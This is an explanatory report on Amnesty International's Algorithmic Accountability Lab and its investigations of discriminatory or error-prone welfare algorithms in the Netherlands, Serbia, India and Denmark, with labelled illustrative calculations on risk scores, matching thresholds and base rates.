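# Damini Satija and Amnesty International on welfare algorithms, human rights and AI regulation

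## 2021: The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the start of Amnesty's algorithm lab

Damini Satija directs Amnesty Tech, Amnesty International's programme on spyware, surveillance, social media and governments' use of AI. She joined Amnesty to set up its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which investigates algorithmic decision-making systems, meaning software that makes or supports official decisions, with or without a human in the process. The Lab began with welfare, where agencies use these systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit and whom to investigate for fraud.

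Satija studied economics at Berkeley and public administration at Columbia, Gutu says in the undated podcast *Algorithmic Accountability... and What That Means from a Human Rights Perspective*. She was then a senior policy adviser at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government on data and AI, and the UK's policy expert on the Council of Europe's committee on AI and human rights. The biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija* lists both posts without dates.

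Her arrival at Amnesty has no published date either. The closest known date is October 2021, when Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* announced that the Lab was launching that year. By about 2023 she was both head of the Lab and a deputy director of Amnesty Tech, judging from the notes to another podcast, *Protecting Society From AI Harms*. She then became interim director, at first while still running the Lab. Amnesty called her director of the programme in February 2025, in *AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025). Her latest known title is "Programme Director at Amnesty Tech", which appeared that December in the launch notice for a toolkit from Amnesty International (2025). Likhita Banerji now heads the Lab. She held the post by 2024, according to her re:publica conference speaker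 page, *Likhita Banerji*, and still held it in May 2026, when she spoke for Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026).

Amnesty announced the Lab in the same press release that launched *Xenophobic Machines*, its report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The report's public spokesperson was Merel Koning, then Amnesty's senior advisor on technology and human rights, and Satija should not be credited with it. The report contains an early, more moderate version of the case against welfare algorithms that the Lab went on to make in other countries.

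### The benefit and the 2013 model

In 2005 the Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit run by the tax authorities. The state refunded a share of each family's childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest households. It paid in advance and calculated the true entitlement afterwards, so a family could end up owing money without having done anything wrong. From 2011 the government, afraid that people were abusing the scheme, made enforcement harsher and automated much of it. The tax authorities also had to show that the money they recovered covered the cost of their new detection methods. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations against families were right.

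In 2013 the tax authorities added what they called the risk classification model. It was a form of risk profiling, which means assessing whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule before there is proof of a breach. The model gave each application and renewal a risk score, which the authorities used to choose whom to investigate.

The developers built the model by comparing past applications that the authorities had classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, each with its own weight. A new application's score was the sum of the points for every factor it met, so applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones scored higher. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who reviewed them by hand and could label the applicant a fraudster.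 One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score.

Amnesty International does not give the weights or the cut-off, so the table below uses invented points and an invented cut-off of 60 to show the effect one such factor can have. Of the three factors in the table, only citizenship is real.

| | Parent A, Dutch citizen | Parent B, not a Dutch citizen |
|---|---|---|
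| Reported a change of income late (invented factor) | 30 | 30 |
| Changed childcare provider (invented factor) | 25 | 25 |
| Not a Dutch citizen (real factor, invented points) | 0 | 10 |
| Risk score | 55 | 65 |
| Result with a cut-off of 60 | Automatic approval | Review by an official |

The two parents have behaved identically and have the same right to the money, but an official reviews B's application solely because of B's citizenship. The ten points would make no difference to a parent who would score 20 or 80 without them. They matter only for parents just under the threshold. Over many thousands of applications, though, that can be a lot of people. If officials can review only a fixed number of files, each non-Dutch parent selected because of the ten points takes the place of a Dutch parent who would otherwise have been reviewed.

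The model also had a self-learning component, so it adjusted itself with experience, without a programmer writing in each change. In its press release, Amnesty International calls the outcome a "discriminatory loop". The reasoning is roughly that if officials look harder at one group, they will find more mistakes there, the mistakes will go back into the model as examples, and the model will then send them more people from that group. This is a plausible inference from the design, but Amnesty offers no record of scores or weights over time that would show how strong the loop was.

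The Dutch model used citizenship directly, as a yes-or-no input. Other systems produce a similar result through a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Amnesty International cites another Dutch fraud-detection system, SyRI, which the authorities used only in designated "problem neighbourhoods", so a person's address could act as a proxy for poverty or an immigrant background. The district court of The Hague prohibited SyRI in February 2020, ruling that it violated human rights.

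### What officials and parents could not see

The civil servant who opened a high-scoring file received no explanation of the score. Amnesty calls the model a black-box system because the people who used it could not see its inputs or workings. Human review is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, but a reviewer who does not know that ten points came from the applicant's nationality cannot discount them.

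Parents knew even less, since nobody told them that an algorithm had selected them or what their score was. Amnesty International points out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision only if the decision is fully automated. The parents who needed an explanation, those whose applications the computer sent to an official, therefore had no right to one because a human had taken part, while parents approved automatically did. The model went into service in 2013, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority did not officially establish that nationality played a role in it until July 2020.

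### From a high score to a debt

The tax authorities immediately suspended payments to selected parents while they investigated. They asked for further proof of entitlement, but parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. A missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider, or a late payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid and stop all future benefits.

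A second rule applied to parents who already had the fraud label. If they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authorities presumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking the facts, and did not let them repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the €3,000 threshold existed only to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

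The threshold was very low, since a single parent with two children and a full-time minimum-wage job could receive more than €3,000 in childcare benefit in one month. The scheme refunded a larger share of costs to poorer families, so they had more to pay back and crossed the threshold sooner. They were also the least able to repay the whole sum at once, and some lost their homes. Amnesty calls the combined effect intersectional discrimination because the model flagged non-Dutch parents as suspicious more often, the repayment rules hit low earners hardest, and many families belonged to both groups.

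In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice done to the victims was unprecedented, and the whole cabinet resigned the next month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The government admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality, and promised at least €30,000 to everyone wrongly accused. Amnesty International objects that the compensation scheme does not cover discrimination by the model itself. Parents can claim for discrimination only if an official also discriminated against them when handling their case.

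The tax authorities also used nationality separately from the risk score. When officials suspected some people from a particular country of organised fraud, they searched the database for everyone else of that nationality. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The authorities reasoned that shared nationality, like family ties, could be a sign of organised abuse. This was profiling by nationality, but a ban on algorithms would not have prevented it, because officials chose the group themselves with a database query and a spreadsheet.

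### The evidence and the government's reply

Amnesty based its description of the model mainly on the Data Protection Authority's 2020 investigation, along with parliamentary and ministerial papers and records of debates. For the harm to families, it relied on *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee's report, and on the press. The central fact, that citizenship counted towards the score, is therefore the regulator's finding. Amnesty added a list of remedies and the legal argument that this use of citizenship amounted to racial profiling.

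Amnesty International also limits its claim. The scandal had many causes, including harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, the refusal to explain decisions and the failure to listen to people who raised the alarm. The report covers what it calls a "small but important" part of this and does not argue that all the harm came from discrimination. It gives no estimate of how many parents were sent to review because of the citizenship factor. The press release is less careful and presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as the result of the biased system. The report does not support so direct a link. A Dutch parent who forgot a signature could lose everything under the same rules, regardless of how citizenship affected their risk score.

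Given the chance to respond before publication, the Dutch government made three objections. One was that checking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International replied that a score that depends partly on Dutch citizenship depends partly on nationality, even though the model grouped all foreign nationalities together. Amnesty is clearly right on this point, as the arithmetic in the example above shows.

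The government also said the Data Protection Authority had not found that officials ended anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty answered that it had never claimed this. The unequal treatment came earlier, when the model selected which parents' files an official would open. Selection alone exposed a parent to what followed.

The last objection was that the model processed no data on race or ethnicity. Strictly speaking, this was true. The citizenship factor would have added points for a German but not for a Dutch citizen of Surinamese descent. To argue that using nationality amounted to racial profiling, Amnesty relies on European case law that treats common nationality as one of the marks of an ethnic group, and on a UN definition under which law enforcement officials engage in racial profiling if they rely "to any degree" on national or ethnic origin. That definition applies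 only if the model counts as law enforcement. The tax authorities said they were merely supervising the accuracy of applications, but Amnesty cites their own policy documents from 2016, which describe supervision as a means of catching errors, abuse and fraud early.

The second step seems sound, although the labels are too narrow, since a civil servant could go straight from an "inaccurate" application to a fraud label. The first is more open to dispute if it rests on the citizenship factor alone. It is more convincing when considered with the Ghanaian search and the officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Whether or not the word "racial" applies, parents were treated unequally by nationality. Non-Dutch parents who lived legally in the country and worked or studied there had the same claim to the benefit as Dutch parents. The law sometimes lets a state consider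 nationality when it decides who is entitled to support, but that does not justify treating foreigners as more likely to cheat.

### What Amnesty asked for in 2021

Amnesty International addressed nine demands to all governments:

1. Set up a framework that prevents human rights violations by algorithmic decision-making systems, monitors their use, holds those responsible to account and gives victims a remedy.
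2. Refrain from using black-box systems in high-risk contexts, such as the detection of social security fraud.
3. Ban self-learning algorithms in the public sector, at the point of deployment, for decisions with legal effect and for decisions or actions that affect people's rights and freedoms or have a major impact on society.
4. Create a public registry with detailed information on the systems that public bodies use.
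5. Give affected people meaningful information about the logic, importance and expected consequences of a decision, however much a human was involved in it.
6. Make human rights impact assessments mandatory and binding. Such an assessment is a structured examination of how a system may affect people's rights, and Amnesty wanted it during design, development, use and evaluation, with the participation of affected communities.
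7. Establish independent human rights oversight, with the power to issue binding decisions.
8. Ban by law the use of data on nationality and ethnicity, "or proxies thereof", in risk scoring that searches for potential offenders or fraud suspects.
9. Provide accountability, effective remedy and redress for the harm that these systems cause.

It also asked the Dutch government to compensate parents for the discrimination itself and to ratify Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, which the Netherlands had signed but not yet ratified.

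These demands would not have abolished risk scoring. A benefits agency could still have ranked applications with a fixed formula if it published the formula, explained the scores, assessed the effects and kept nationality and ethnicity out. How much scoring this would allow depends on the three words about proxies in the eighth demand. Amnesty notes that ethnic minorities make up a large part of the Dutch low-income population, so even income is somewhat correlated with ethnicity. If every feature of that kind counts as a proxy, a welfare agency has few left to score with. Amnesty did not say in 2021 how strong a correlation had to be before the ban applied. By June 2026, Amnesty International (2026) had stopped trying to separate good risk profiling from bad and wanted public authorities to end the practice.

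In 2021 the government answered that improvements were under way. It pointed to an assessment framework for algorithms, a human rights impact assessment and a guide to non-discriminatory AI. Amnesty International observed that all of them were voluntary, so they fell short of the binding duties it had asked for. In January the prime minister had told parliament that he was willing "in principle" to exclude nationality as a risk indicator, unless there was an objective justification for using it. That exception would have left the decision to the same agencies that had thought their use of nationality was justified.

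### Student grants: the same problem without nationality

Amnesty returned to the Netherlands in 2024 with *Profiled Without Protection*, a briefing on DUO, the agency that pays out student grants. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and DUO used risk scores to choose whose living arrangements to check. The scores were based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. They did not use nationality or ethnicity, but students with a migration background still came under suspicion more often, because they were more likely to be in vocational education and to live close to their parents, both of which raised the score. A ban on nationality data alone would not have changed this system. The education minister apologised in March 2024 for what the government accepted was indirect discrimination, and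 that November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

In 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an official advisory body, called for a halt to data-driven profiling.

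## 2022 to 2024: Databases that decide who qualifies for benefits in Serbia and India

Many welfare agencies use an eligibility registry, a database that joins official records to determine or check who qualifies for a benefit. The Dutch risk model estimated how likely an application was to be incorrect, whereas a registry supplies supposed facts, such as that a man has 90,000 dinars in the bank, and officials compare them with the legal limits. A family can therefore lose its benefits without ever being scored for fraud. A registry typically fails because a fact is wrong, out of date or about somebody else. Such an error is in principle easier to expose than a biased score, since a person either owns a car or does not, but the people who had to expose it in Serbia and in the Indian state of Telangana had often just lost the benefit they lived on.

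### How Serbia's Social Card registry works

Serbia's parliament adopted the Social Card Law in February 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The government started with several larger municipalities and had extended the registry to 167 cities and towns by September 2023. It promised a fairer distribution of money and less fraud. The registry also spared many applicants the trip from office to office to collect paper certificates. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation*, published in December 2023, pieces together how it works:

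1. Software collects data on applicants and recipients from the tax administration, the interior ministry (which registers cars), the pension fund, the employment service and the property records. Context's *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out* puts the number of data points at 130, while A 11 Initiative's *Two Years of the Social Card Law*, by a Belgrade group that gives free legal aid, counts about 135. The law also covers "related persons", who can include a former partner.
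2. The software compares the data with the conditions for each benefit, which older laws set. In October 2023 the income limit for social assistance was 11,445 dinars (€97) a month per person, below the absolute poverty line of 12,500. There are also limits on land, housing and other property.
3. If the data and the conditions do not fit, the local Centre for Social Work receives a notice marked red, yellow or green for urgency. Some notices concern extra benefits that a person could claim. The labour ministry counted 106,838 of these in the first year.
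4. A social worker investigates and decides.

A human formally makes the final decision, but the law makes the registry the authoritative source of data, and a recipient who disputes an entry must get it corrected in the database it came from. Recipients repeatedly told Amnesty International that social workers blamed "the new system from Belgrade" and said they could do nothing. Some social workers said they had no technical means of overriding a notice. Others were afraid to, because the ministry could now monitor what they did. Before the registry, a social worker who saw three cars in a destitute man's name could assume that he had sold them for scrap.

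In the talk *The Social Card Registry in Serbia*, Amnesty researcher Sesar says the system involves no algorithmic decision-making, only a "fairly rudimentary" selection of cases for review. She seems to reserve the term for software that makes the decision itself. The registry does qualify under the wider definition, which includes software that supports an official's decision. Still, her description is more accurate than the one in A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026), which says that the registry automates the termination of benefits. The interviews describe officials who could disagree with a notice but mostly did not, or did not believe they could.

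### Bogdan's bank account

Amnesty's researchers worked on the report from November 2022 to September 2023. They visited Serbia three times and interviewed 21 recipients, 15 of them Roma and seven either disabled or caring for someone. They also spoke to four social workers, eight officials and eight people from civil society groups, and read the case files of five people who had appealed. The ministry refused to release full documentation, so the researchers worked out how the registry operates from the law, tender papers, training materials and letters. All 21 recipients had lost support at some point after the law took effect, so their accounts can show how the system fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

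Bogdan, a Roma father of four in Belgrade, tried to renew his family's assistance in March 2023. The centre told him he had too much money in his bank account, but he said he had no bank account. The report gives the supposed balance as 90,000 dinars (€770) in one place and 95,000 in another. It adds that the registry also listed a car he had sold for scrap in 2020. The centre could not tell him which bank held the money and said he had to get the paperwork proving that the entry was wrong. When Amnesty met him that April, he was still trying to get the proof from the tax administration, so his claim about the money remained unconfirmed.

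Two other cases are better documented. Brane, who also lived in Belgrade, lost assistance over a supposed 100,000 dinars. After weeks of visits to different offices, the tax administration confirmed its mistake, but his family still could not get the money back because he had a car, which he could not use or sell until he repaid the loan he had bought it with. Jelena, a single mother, had worked four days and earned 6,000 dinars, but the tax data showed 150,000. She brought a decision from the state's social insurance register confirming the lower figure, but the centre still stopped her assistance.

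A human rights organisation paid 20,000 dinars into Mirjana's account towards the funeral of her daughter, who died in February 2023. The registry flagged the donation as income, and the centre stopped her assistance. She won her second appeal that November. The ministry disputes most of the facts, blames a social worker's error and insists that errors in the data were impossible. Even on the ministry's account, the safeguard it relies on failed, because the person checking the notice made a mistake.

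A person who loses assistance has 15 days to appeal, which is very little time to find out which database holds the error, travel to the agency responsible and obtain a certificate. Anyone who misses the deadline must wait three months to reapply. Several people said social workers advised them to wait and reapply rather than appeal, which meant three months without support even if the decision to stop their assistance was wrong.

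The registry also responds faster to a rise in income than to a fall. Extra earnings in one month prompt a notice, but once a person has lost assistance, the software stops processing their data and stores it in a "passive state" for ten years. If their income falls again the next month, nothing happens until they reapply. The ministry argues that data protection law forbids it to keep processing these people's data unless they ask. That is reasonable for people who have left the system, but it does not explain the case of Katarina, in Kraljevo. The centre fixed her assistance for nine months based on her household's earnings in November 2022, although they made their living from scrap and their income changed every month.

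### Why scrap collectors and disabled people were exposed

Many Roma in Serbia cannot find regular jobs and live partly from collecting metal, glass and cardboard. This work put their benefits at risk under the registry. People who buy old cars for scrap often pay cash and never transfer the title, to avoid tax, so the cars stay in the seller's name. Dinko's family of nine lost its assistance over two cars that his father had sold years earlier but never deregistered, and got it back with the help of a legal aid group.

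The registry also caused problems because it now recorded scrap dealers' payments to collectors as income. In one informal settlement in Kraljevo, over a hundred families lost assistance in the first months, according to staff at the local centre. Milan, who lived in the town, said he had lost 8,000 dinars a month because he made one or two thousand from old tins. Some recorded sums were implausible. A 11 Initiative found that one Belgrade collector's registered income implied he had gathered and sold 22 tonnes of cardboard in a month.

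But many of the entries were probably accurate. Serbian law already barred people from combining assistance with earnings above the limit, and social workers had quietly ignored small amounts. Correcting every record would not have helped a family whose few thousand dinars from scrap exceeded the limit. Such a family would need a higher limit or an exemption for small earnings, and Amnesty International asks for both.

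There is less evidence about disabled people. Serbia uses a strict medical test to decide who is unable to work. Many people with mental illness or chronic conditions do not meet its criteria, so they count as "able-bodied" and receive assistance for only nine months of the year. They have more reason than most to pick up small earnings, which the registry then detects, and it is harder for them to visit one office after another to correct a record. Milan was too ill to work full time. But the nine-month rule is older than the registry, and much of the hardship that disabled interviewees described came from that rule and the low level of assistance. The report does not compare how often the registry flagged disabled people or Roma with how often it flagged others, because the ministry did not release those figures. Amnesty therefore says that the effect "may amount to" indirect discrimination.

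### What the falling numbers can show

In August 2023 Serbia had 176,000 recipients of social assistance, 35,000 fewer than in March 2022. This is the most quoted figure about the registry, and it does not measure the registry's effect. It is the difference between two totals. People also leave the rolls when they die, find work or move away, while new applicants join. The number was falling before the law took effect, too, as the ministry's data obtained by A 11 Initiative show:

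| Date | Recipients |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 244,160 |
| 2019 | 226,897 |
| February 2022 | 211,266 |
| End of 2022 | 182,773 |
| February 2024 | 168,307 |
| March 2025 | 152,982 |
| March 2026 | 150,226 |

The decline in Serbia sped up. The number of recipients fell by about 33,000 between 2018 and February 2022, then by about 28,000 in the next ten months. The timing makes the registry a plausible cause, but it was introduced gradually. According to one resident, the centre in Kraljevo began applying the law only in May 2023, after the steepest part of the fall. The larger municipalities that started first might still account for much of the decline. The ministry has published none of the data needed to check this: the number of people who lost assistance after a notice, the reason in each case and the share of decisions that were wrong.

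Ladjevac (2024) reports in *Two years of the implementation of the Law on social card* that Nikola Selaković, then Serbia's labour minister, said officials had removed almost 15,000 people because they were dead, including a man in whose name the state had paid assistance for 20 years after his death. If that is right, the registry corrected some real errors, but deaths would still not explain about 28,000 of the 43,000 recipients lost by February 2024. Officials have also credited a stronger economy, but Amnesty points out that the absolute poverty rate stayed at about 7%.

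Recipients filed 361 appeals in the first two years, compared with more than 100,000 notices of suspected increases in income or property. They filed 1,818 in the first four years. A 11 Initiative takes the low number as a sign that people do not know their rights, but it could also mean that most decisions were correct. Recipients have 15 days to appeal and social workers advise against it, so the number is weak evidence for either explanation.

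### The replies, and a court that has not ruled

In Amnesty International's press release for the report, Satija, then head of the Lab, said the registry proved that automating social assistance "can exacerbate inequality, entrench or scale discrimination". She also said that thousands of people with no other income had been "locked out of the social safety net", though the report's wording is "possibly thousands". Satija wanted governments and the World Bank to assess the human rights risks before and during the use of such systems, and not to introduce a system if they could not prevent those risks.

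The Serbian authorities rejected the findings. The ministry denied that the registry involved any level of automation, which is hard to reconcile with software that gathers records, compares them and issues notices. It called its income data "100% accurate" but conceded that the source databases could contain errors, which it considered the recipients' job to correct. It refused to publish the source code, citing intellectual property and a risk to personal data. Amnesty's answer on personal data is convincing, since code does not contain the records it processes, and the Netherlands and France have published similar code.

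The World Bank paid for the registry as part of an €82.6 million loan and made adopting the Social Card Law a condition. The ministry says the Bank also helped with the concept, the technical specifications and the drafting of the law. The Bank sees such registries as a way to find poor households quickly and direct limited money to them. It promotes them as "inclusion systems", according to RFE/RL's *Amnesty International Faults Serbia, World Bank For 'Stripping' Vulnerable Of Social Assistance*. The Bank had not responded to the Serbian findings by the time of publication, despite five requests for an interview, so it is unclear whether it ever assessed the risks to the people the registry would check.

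The A 11 Initiative asked Serbia's Constitutional Court to review the law in April 2022, before the report came out. It argued, among other things, that people had no chance to have their views considered when software processed their data, although a Council of Europe convention requires this. That November, Amnesty and seven other organisations submitted a legal opinion in support. According to ESCR-Net's *Serbia joins the group of countries where discriminatory government-driven algorithms are challenged*, they argued that the system seemed designed to exclude existing recipients, that recipients had no reliable way to check or contest the data, and that collecting so much of it in one place was intrusive surveillance. Biljana Đorđević, an opposition member of parliament, made a separate filing in July 2023.

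The court had still not ruled by 3 June 2026. Among the challengers, A 11 Initiative wants parliament to repeal the law, while Sesar asked only for a pause until the authorities had assessed the risks and put safeguards in place.

### Telangana: when two people become one

Telangana, a southern Indian state with more than 30 million residents, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare, including the ration cards that entitle poor families to subsidised food. Before considering income, the system has to determine which records in different databases belong to the same person. Doing this with software is called entity resolution, and Amnesty's Lab published a technical explainer on it in April 2024.

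The software usually begins by putting names, dates and addresses into a common format. It then selects pairs of records to compare, such as those from the same district, because comparing every possible pair would take too long. For each pair, it calculates how similar the names, addresses and other details are and combines the results into one score. If the score passes a set threshold, the software treats the two records as belonging to one person and merges them into a single profile.

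The software has to match names despite differences in spelling, because clerks write the same Telugu or Urdu name in several ways in Latin letters. This can also link the records of two different people. In the invented example below, one woman has a ration card and the other owns a car.

| | Ration card file | Car register | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Lakshmi Devi | Laxmi Devi | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
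| Husband's name | Ramesh | Ramesh | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Address | 12-3-45 Gandhi Nagar | 12-3-54 Gandhi Nagar | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Total | | | | | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the software merges them and lists the first woman as a car owner, so she no longer qualifies for cheap rice. A threshold of 0.95 would keep them apart, but it would also miss more real car owners whose names or addresses a clerk had written differently. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so choosing a threshold partly means deciding who should bear the mistakes.

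At this scale, even a small error rate can wrongly deny food to many households. Suppose a state checks 9 million households, of which 450,000 own a car, and the software finds all of those. If it also wrongly assigns a car to 0.5% of the other 8.55 million, 42,750 households lose their food by mistake. The software would be right about more than 99% of the households it checked, but nearly 9% of those it flagged would not own a car.

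The evidence that this happened comes from journalists. In January 2024 Al Jazeera published an investigation by Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi, produced with The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists. It described Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose family lost its subsidised food because the system had listed her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as a car owner. The system had apparently confused him with a man called Syed Hyder Ali. As in Serbia, the family had to convince officials of the mistake, in this case that the car was not theirs.

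According to the same investigation, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. The state had said it was removing people who were not entitled to the food. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cards cancelled since 2016. Officials received 491,899 applications and had processed 205,734 by that July. They found 15,471 of those applicants eligible, or 7.5%.

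That percentage should not be applied to all 1.86 million cards, because people who reapplied may differ from those who did not, and the total covers all cancellations, whatever part the software played. But the state itself recognised the 15,471 families as entitled to food after cancelling their cards, and officials still had more than 286,000 applications to check at that point.

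## 2024 to 2026: Fraud scoring in Denmark, Sweden and France

The Danish, Swedish and French benefits agencies all scored people to choose whom to investigate, as the Dutch tax authorities had done. None of the three agencies fully opened its system to outsiders. In Denmark, Amnesty got redacted design documents and a few totals. Journalists in Sweden got the results of thousands of investigations but never saw the model, while campaigners and journalists in France got code but no results. Outsiders can learn from a model's inputs that it treats people differently by nationality, for example, but they need results to learn how many people this affects and how often the model is right about them.

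### Denmark's merged registers

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) is the public authority that pays out pensions, child benefits, parental leave and other benefits. In 2021 it paid about 241 billion kroner (€32 billion) to 2.4 million people. It has no employees of its own. ATP, a pension company that the state set up by law, supplies the staff and the IT and designs the fraud models, partly with an IT company called NNIT.

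Danish law lets UDK merge public registers without the consent of the people in them. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) lists data on addresses, citizenship, family relationships, housing, income, tax, health, company ownership and cars. The data also cover other members of a recipient's household. The employment ministry's labour market agency replied that UDK may combine only non-sensitive data, which seems to conflict with the inclusion of health data on that list.

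Models search the merged data and produce what UDK calls a "wonderlist" of cases that raise questions. A control team at UDK or in the municipality then decides which to investigate. Like the Dutch model, the Danish models look for signs of fraud or error, but only among people who already receive benefits. In 2019 UDK had up to 60 algorithms, for fraud detection and other purposes. The control team estimated that the algorithms supplied about 1,800 of the 5,000 to 6,000 cases it handled each year. The rest came from neighbours, the police and other authorities.

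The "Really Single" model checks single parents and single pensioners, who receive more money than people with partners. It uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits recipients into smaller groups by features such as the size of their homes. People who resemble many others stay grouped with them through many splits, but unusual people are isolated after a few, and the model flags them. Its known inputs include income, marital status, previous cohabitation, time spent in the area and the country, home size and number of rooms. Housing and residence count heavily. According to UDK's documents, the income input helps to find people who earn so little that they probably could not manage alone.

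"Model Abroad" is used to find pensioners who have left Denmark without telling the authorities. It uses citizenship, border crossings, property, bank accounts, income and other data to estimate how strong a person's ties are to each country, compared with other recipients' ties. UDK concentrated its search on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Denmark has agreements that make such checks simpler within the area.

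Amnesty also obtained documents on two other models. One looks for unusual patterns of sick leave, but UDK had redacted too many of its inputs for further analysis. The other looks for fictitious jobs used to claim maternity benefit. Its developers trained it on only about 30 known cases, all from 2016.

### What the Danish documents can establish

Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab investigated the system with Amnesty Denmark from May 2022 to April 2024. The researchers conducted 34 interviews with officials, politicians, academics, journalists and recipients, and held two focus groups with a total of 12 disabled people. They also surveyed caseworkers in 25 women's shelters and sent information requests to UDK, the ministry, the data protection authority and four municipalities. Journalists who had previously investigated UDK shared documents with the researchers.

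UDK refused a joint audit and access to its code and data because it thought fraudsters could exploit the information. It released documents on the four models but blacked out many inputs and their weights. The Lab also asked for results by demographic group. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, the Lab's account for a network of investigative journalists, UDK said it held no such data and constantly overwrote its lists of high-risk cases.

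The finding about citizenship does not depend on those results, because Model Abroad uses citizenship as an input and so treats people differently by nationality, at least to some degree. David Nolan, who co-wrote the report, told the news agency AFP that this directly violates the right to non-discrimination, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024).

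UDK replied that citizenship carries little weight. It said the model selects only people who have weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties to another country, and that citizenship alone never creates more than a weak tie. Foreign citizenship therefore cannot put anyone on the list by itself. But it could still turn a weak tie into a medium one for somebody who also has a bank account abroad, as the ten points made the difference for Parent B in the Dutch example.

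UDK has a better reason to look at foreign ties than the Dutch tax authorities had, since it wants to know whether a pensioner has moved abroad. One official argued that foreign citizens have more incentive to leave when they retire because they have family to go home to. Amnesty International answers that simpler indicators exist, such as tax residence, though that may not help much with people who leave without telling anyone. Still, citizenship is the hardest of these inputs to defend, because border crossings and property abroad are more direct evidence of where a person lives.

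The case against Really Single depends much more on missing data. Amnesty International argues that a model that looks for unusual households will tend to pick out migrants, disabled people and the poor. It cites a 2022 study of older people in Denmark, which found that 3% of the ethnic Danish majority shared a home with children and grandchildren, compared with 14% of Arab elders, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. This makes household size a plausible proxy for ethnicity, but it does not establish that the model flags these families more often, because other inputs could offset the effect. Amnesty mostly writes that the model "risks" discriminating.

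The interviews cannot fill this gap. One man said that because his wife of 46 years had moved into a nursing home, his municipality sent him a letter asking whether he was still married. His story shows how badly officials can misread an unusual household, but nothing in it connects the letter to a model. The researchers also had trouble finding people who would talk about a fraud investigation, since many feared a backlash from the authorities.

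UDK rejected the finding that discriminatory structures are embedded in its models. It said that the law permits its use of data and that a caseworker reviews every case before the agency acts. Its staff had told the Lab that they wanted the models to catch about the same share of real cases in each demographic group. It is unclear how they could check this without demographic data, and UDK had kept no record of its tests. Even if the models met this goal, they could still flag innocent people in one group more often than in another.

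People may never find out that a model selected them. Copenhagen's standard letter tells them that a "registry comparison" has selected them and that the municipality will check where they live, but it does not mention an algorithm. An official said recipients often phone to ask what the letter means.

### Why most of the people a model flags can be innocent

The report's most quoted number is about Model Abroad. As Fortune put it, 90% of the cases opened because of the model turned out not to be fraudulent. The number comes from figures for 2023 that UDK sent to Amnesty shortly before publication:

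| Model | Cases taken from the model | Investigations opened | Benefits stopped or cut | Share of investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | 412 | 292 | 135 | 46% |
| Model Abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 | 10% |
| Parental leave checks | 491 | 207 | 72 | 35% |

The last column is a rough measure of precision, the share of flagged cases in which investigators confirm the suspected fraud or error. For Model Abroad it is 10%, or 7% if one counts all 511 cases. UDK warns that an investigation opened in one year may end in another, so the 36 cases may not all be among the 351. The 36 also include honest errors, so the share that was fraud may be lower.

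UDK prefers to judge its models by the share of cases that the control team considers worth investigating. Model Abroad scores 69% on this measure, which Amnesty International rightly criticises because it leaves out how the investigations end. Amnesty also questions whether the models are effective at all, and argues that intruding on people's privacy with an ineffective tool cannot be necessary.

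Low precision does not settle that question. The model has to be compared with the base rate, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that involve fraud or error. This is the success rate that investigators would expect if they picked people at random. The report gives no base rate for Danish pensions, so suppose that it is 1%. Out of 100,000 pensioners, 1,000 have moved abroad without saying so. A model flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 7% of everybody else:

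- It catches 800 of the 1,000 who have moved.
- It also flags 6,930 of the 99,000 who have not.
- Its precision is 800 out of 7,730, or about 10%.

If investigators checked 7,730 pensioners at random, they would find only about 77 who had moved. The model is ten times better than a lottery, and yet nine out of ten people it flags have done nothing wrong. As in the Telangana example, a small error rate produces a long list of mistakes, because there are 99 innocent people for each guilty one. The same model would perform very differently with another base rate:

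| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 6,993 | 1% |
| 1% | 800 | 6,930 | 10% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 6,300 | 56% |

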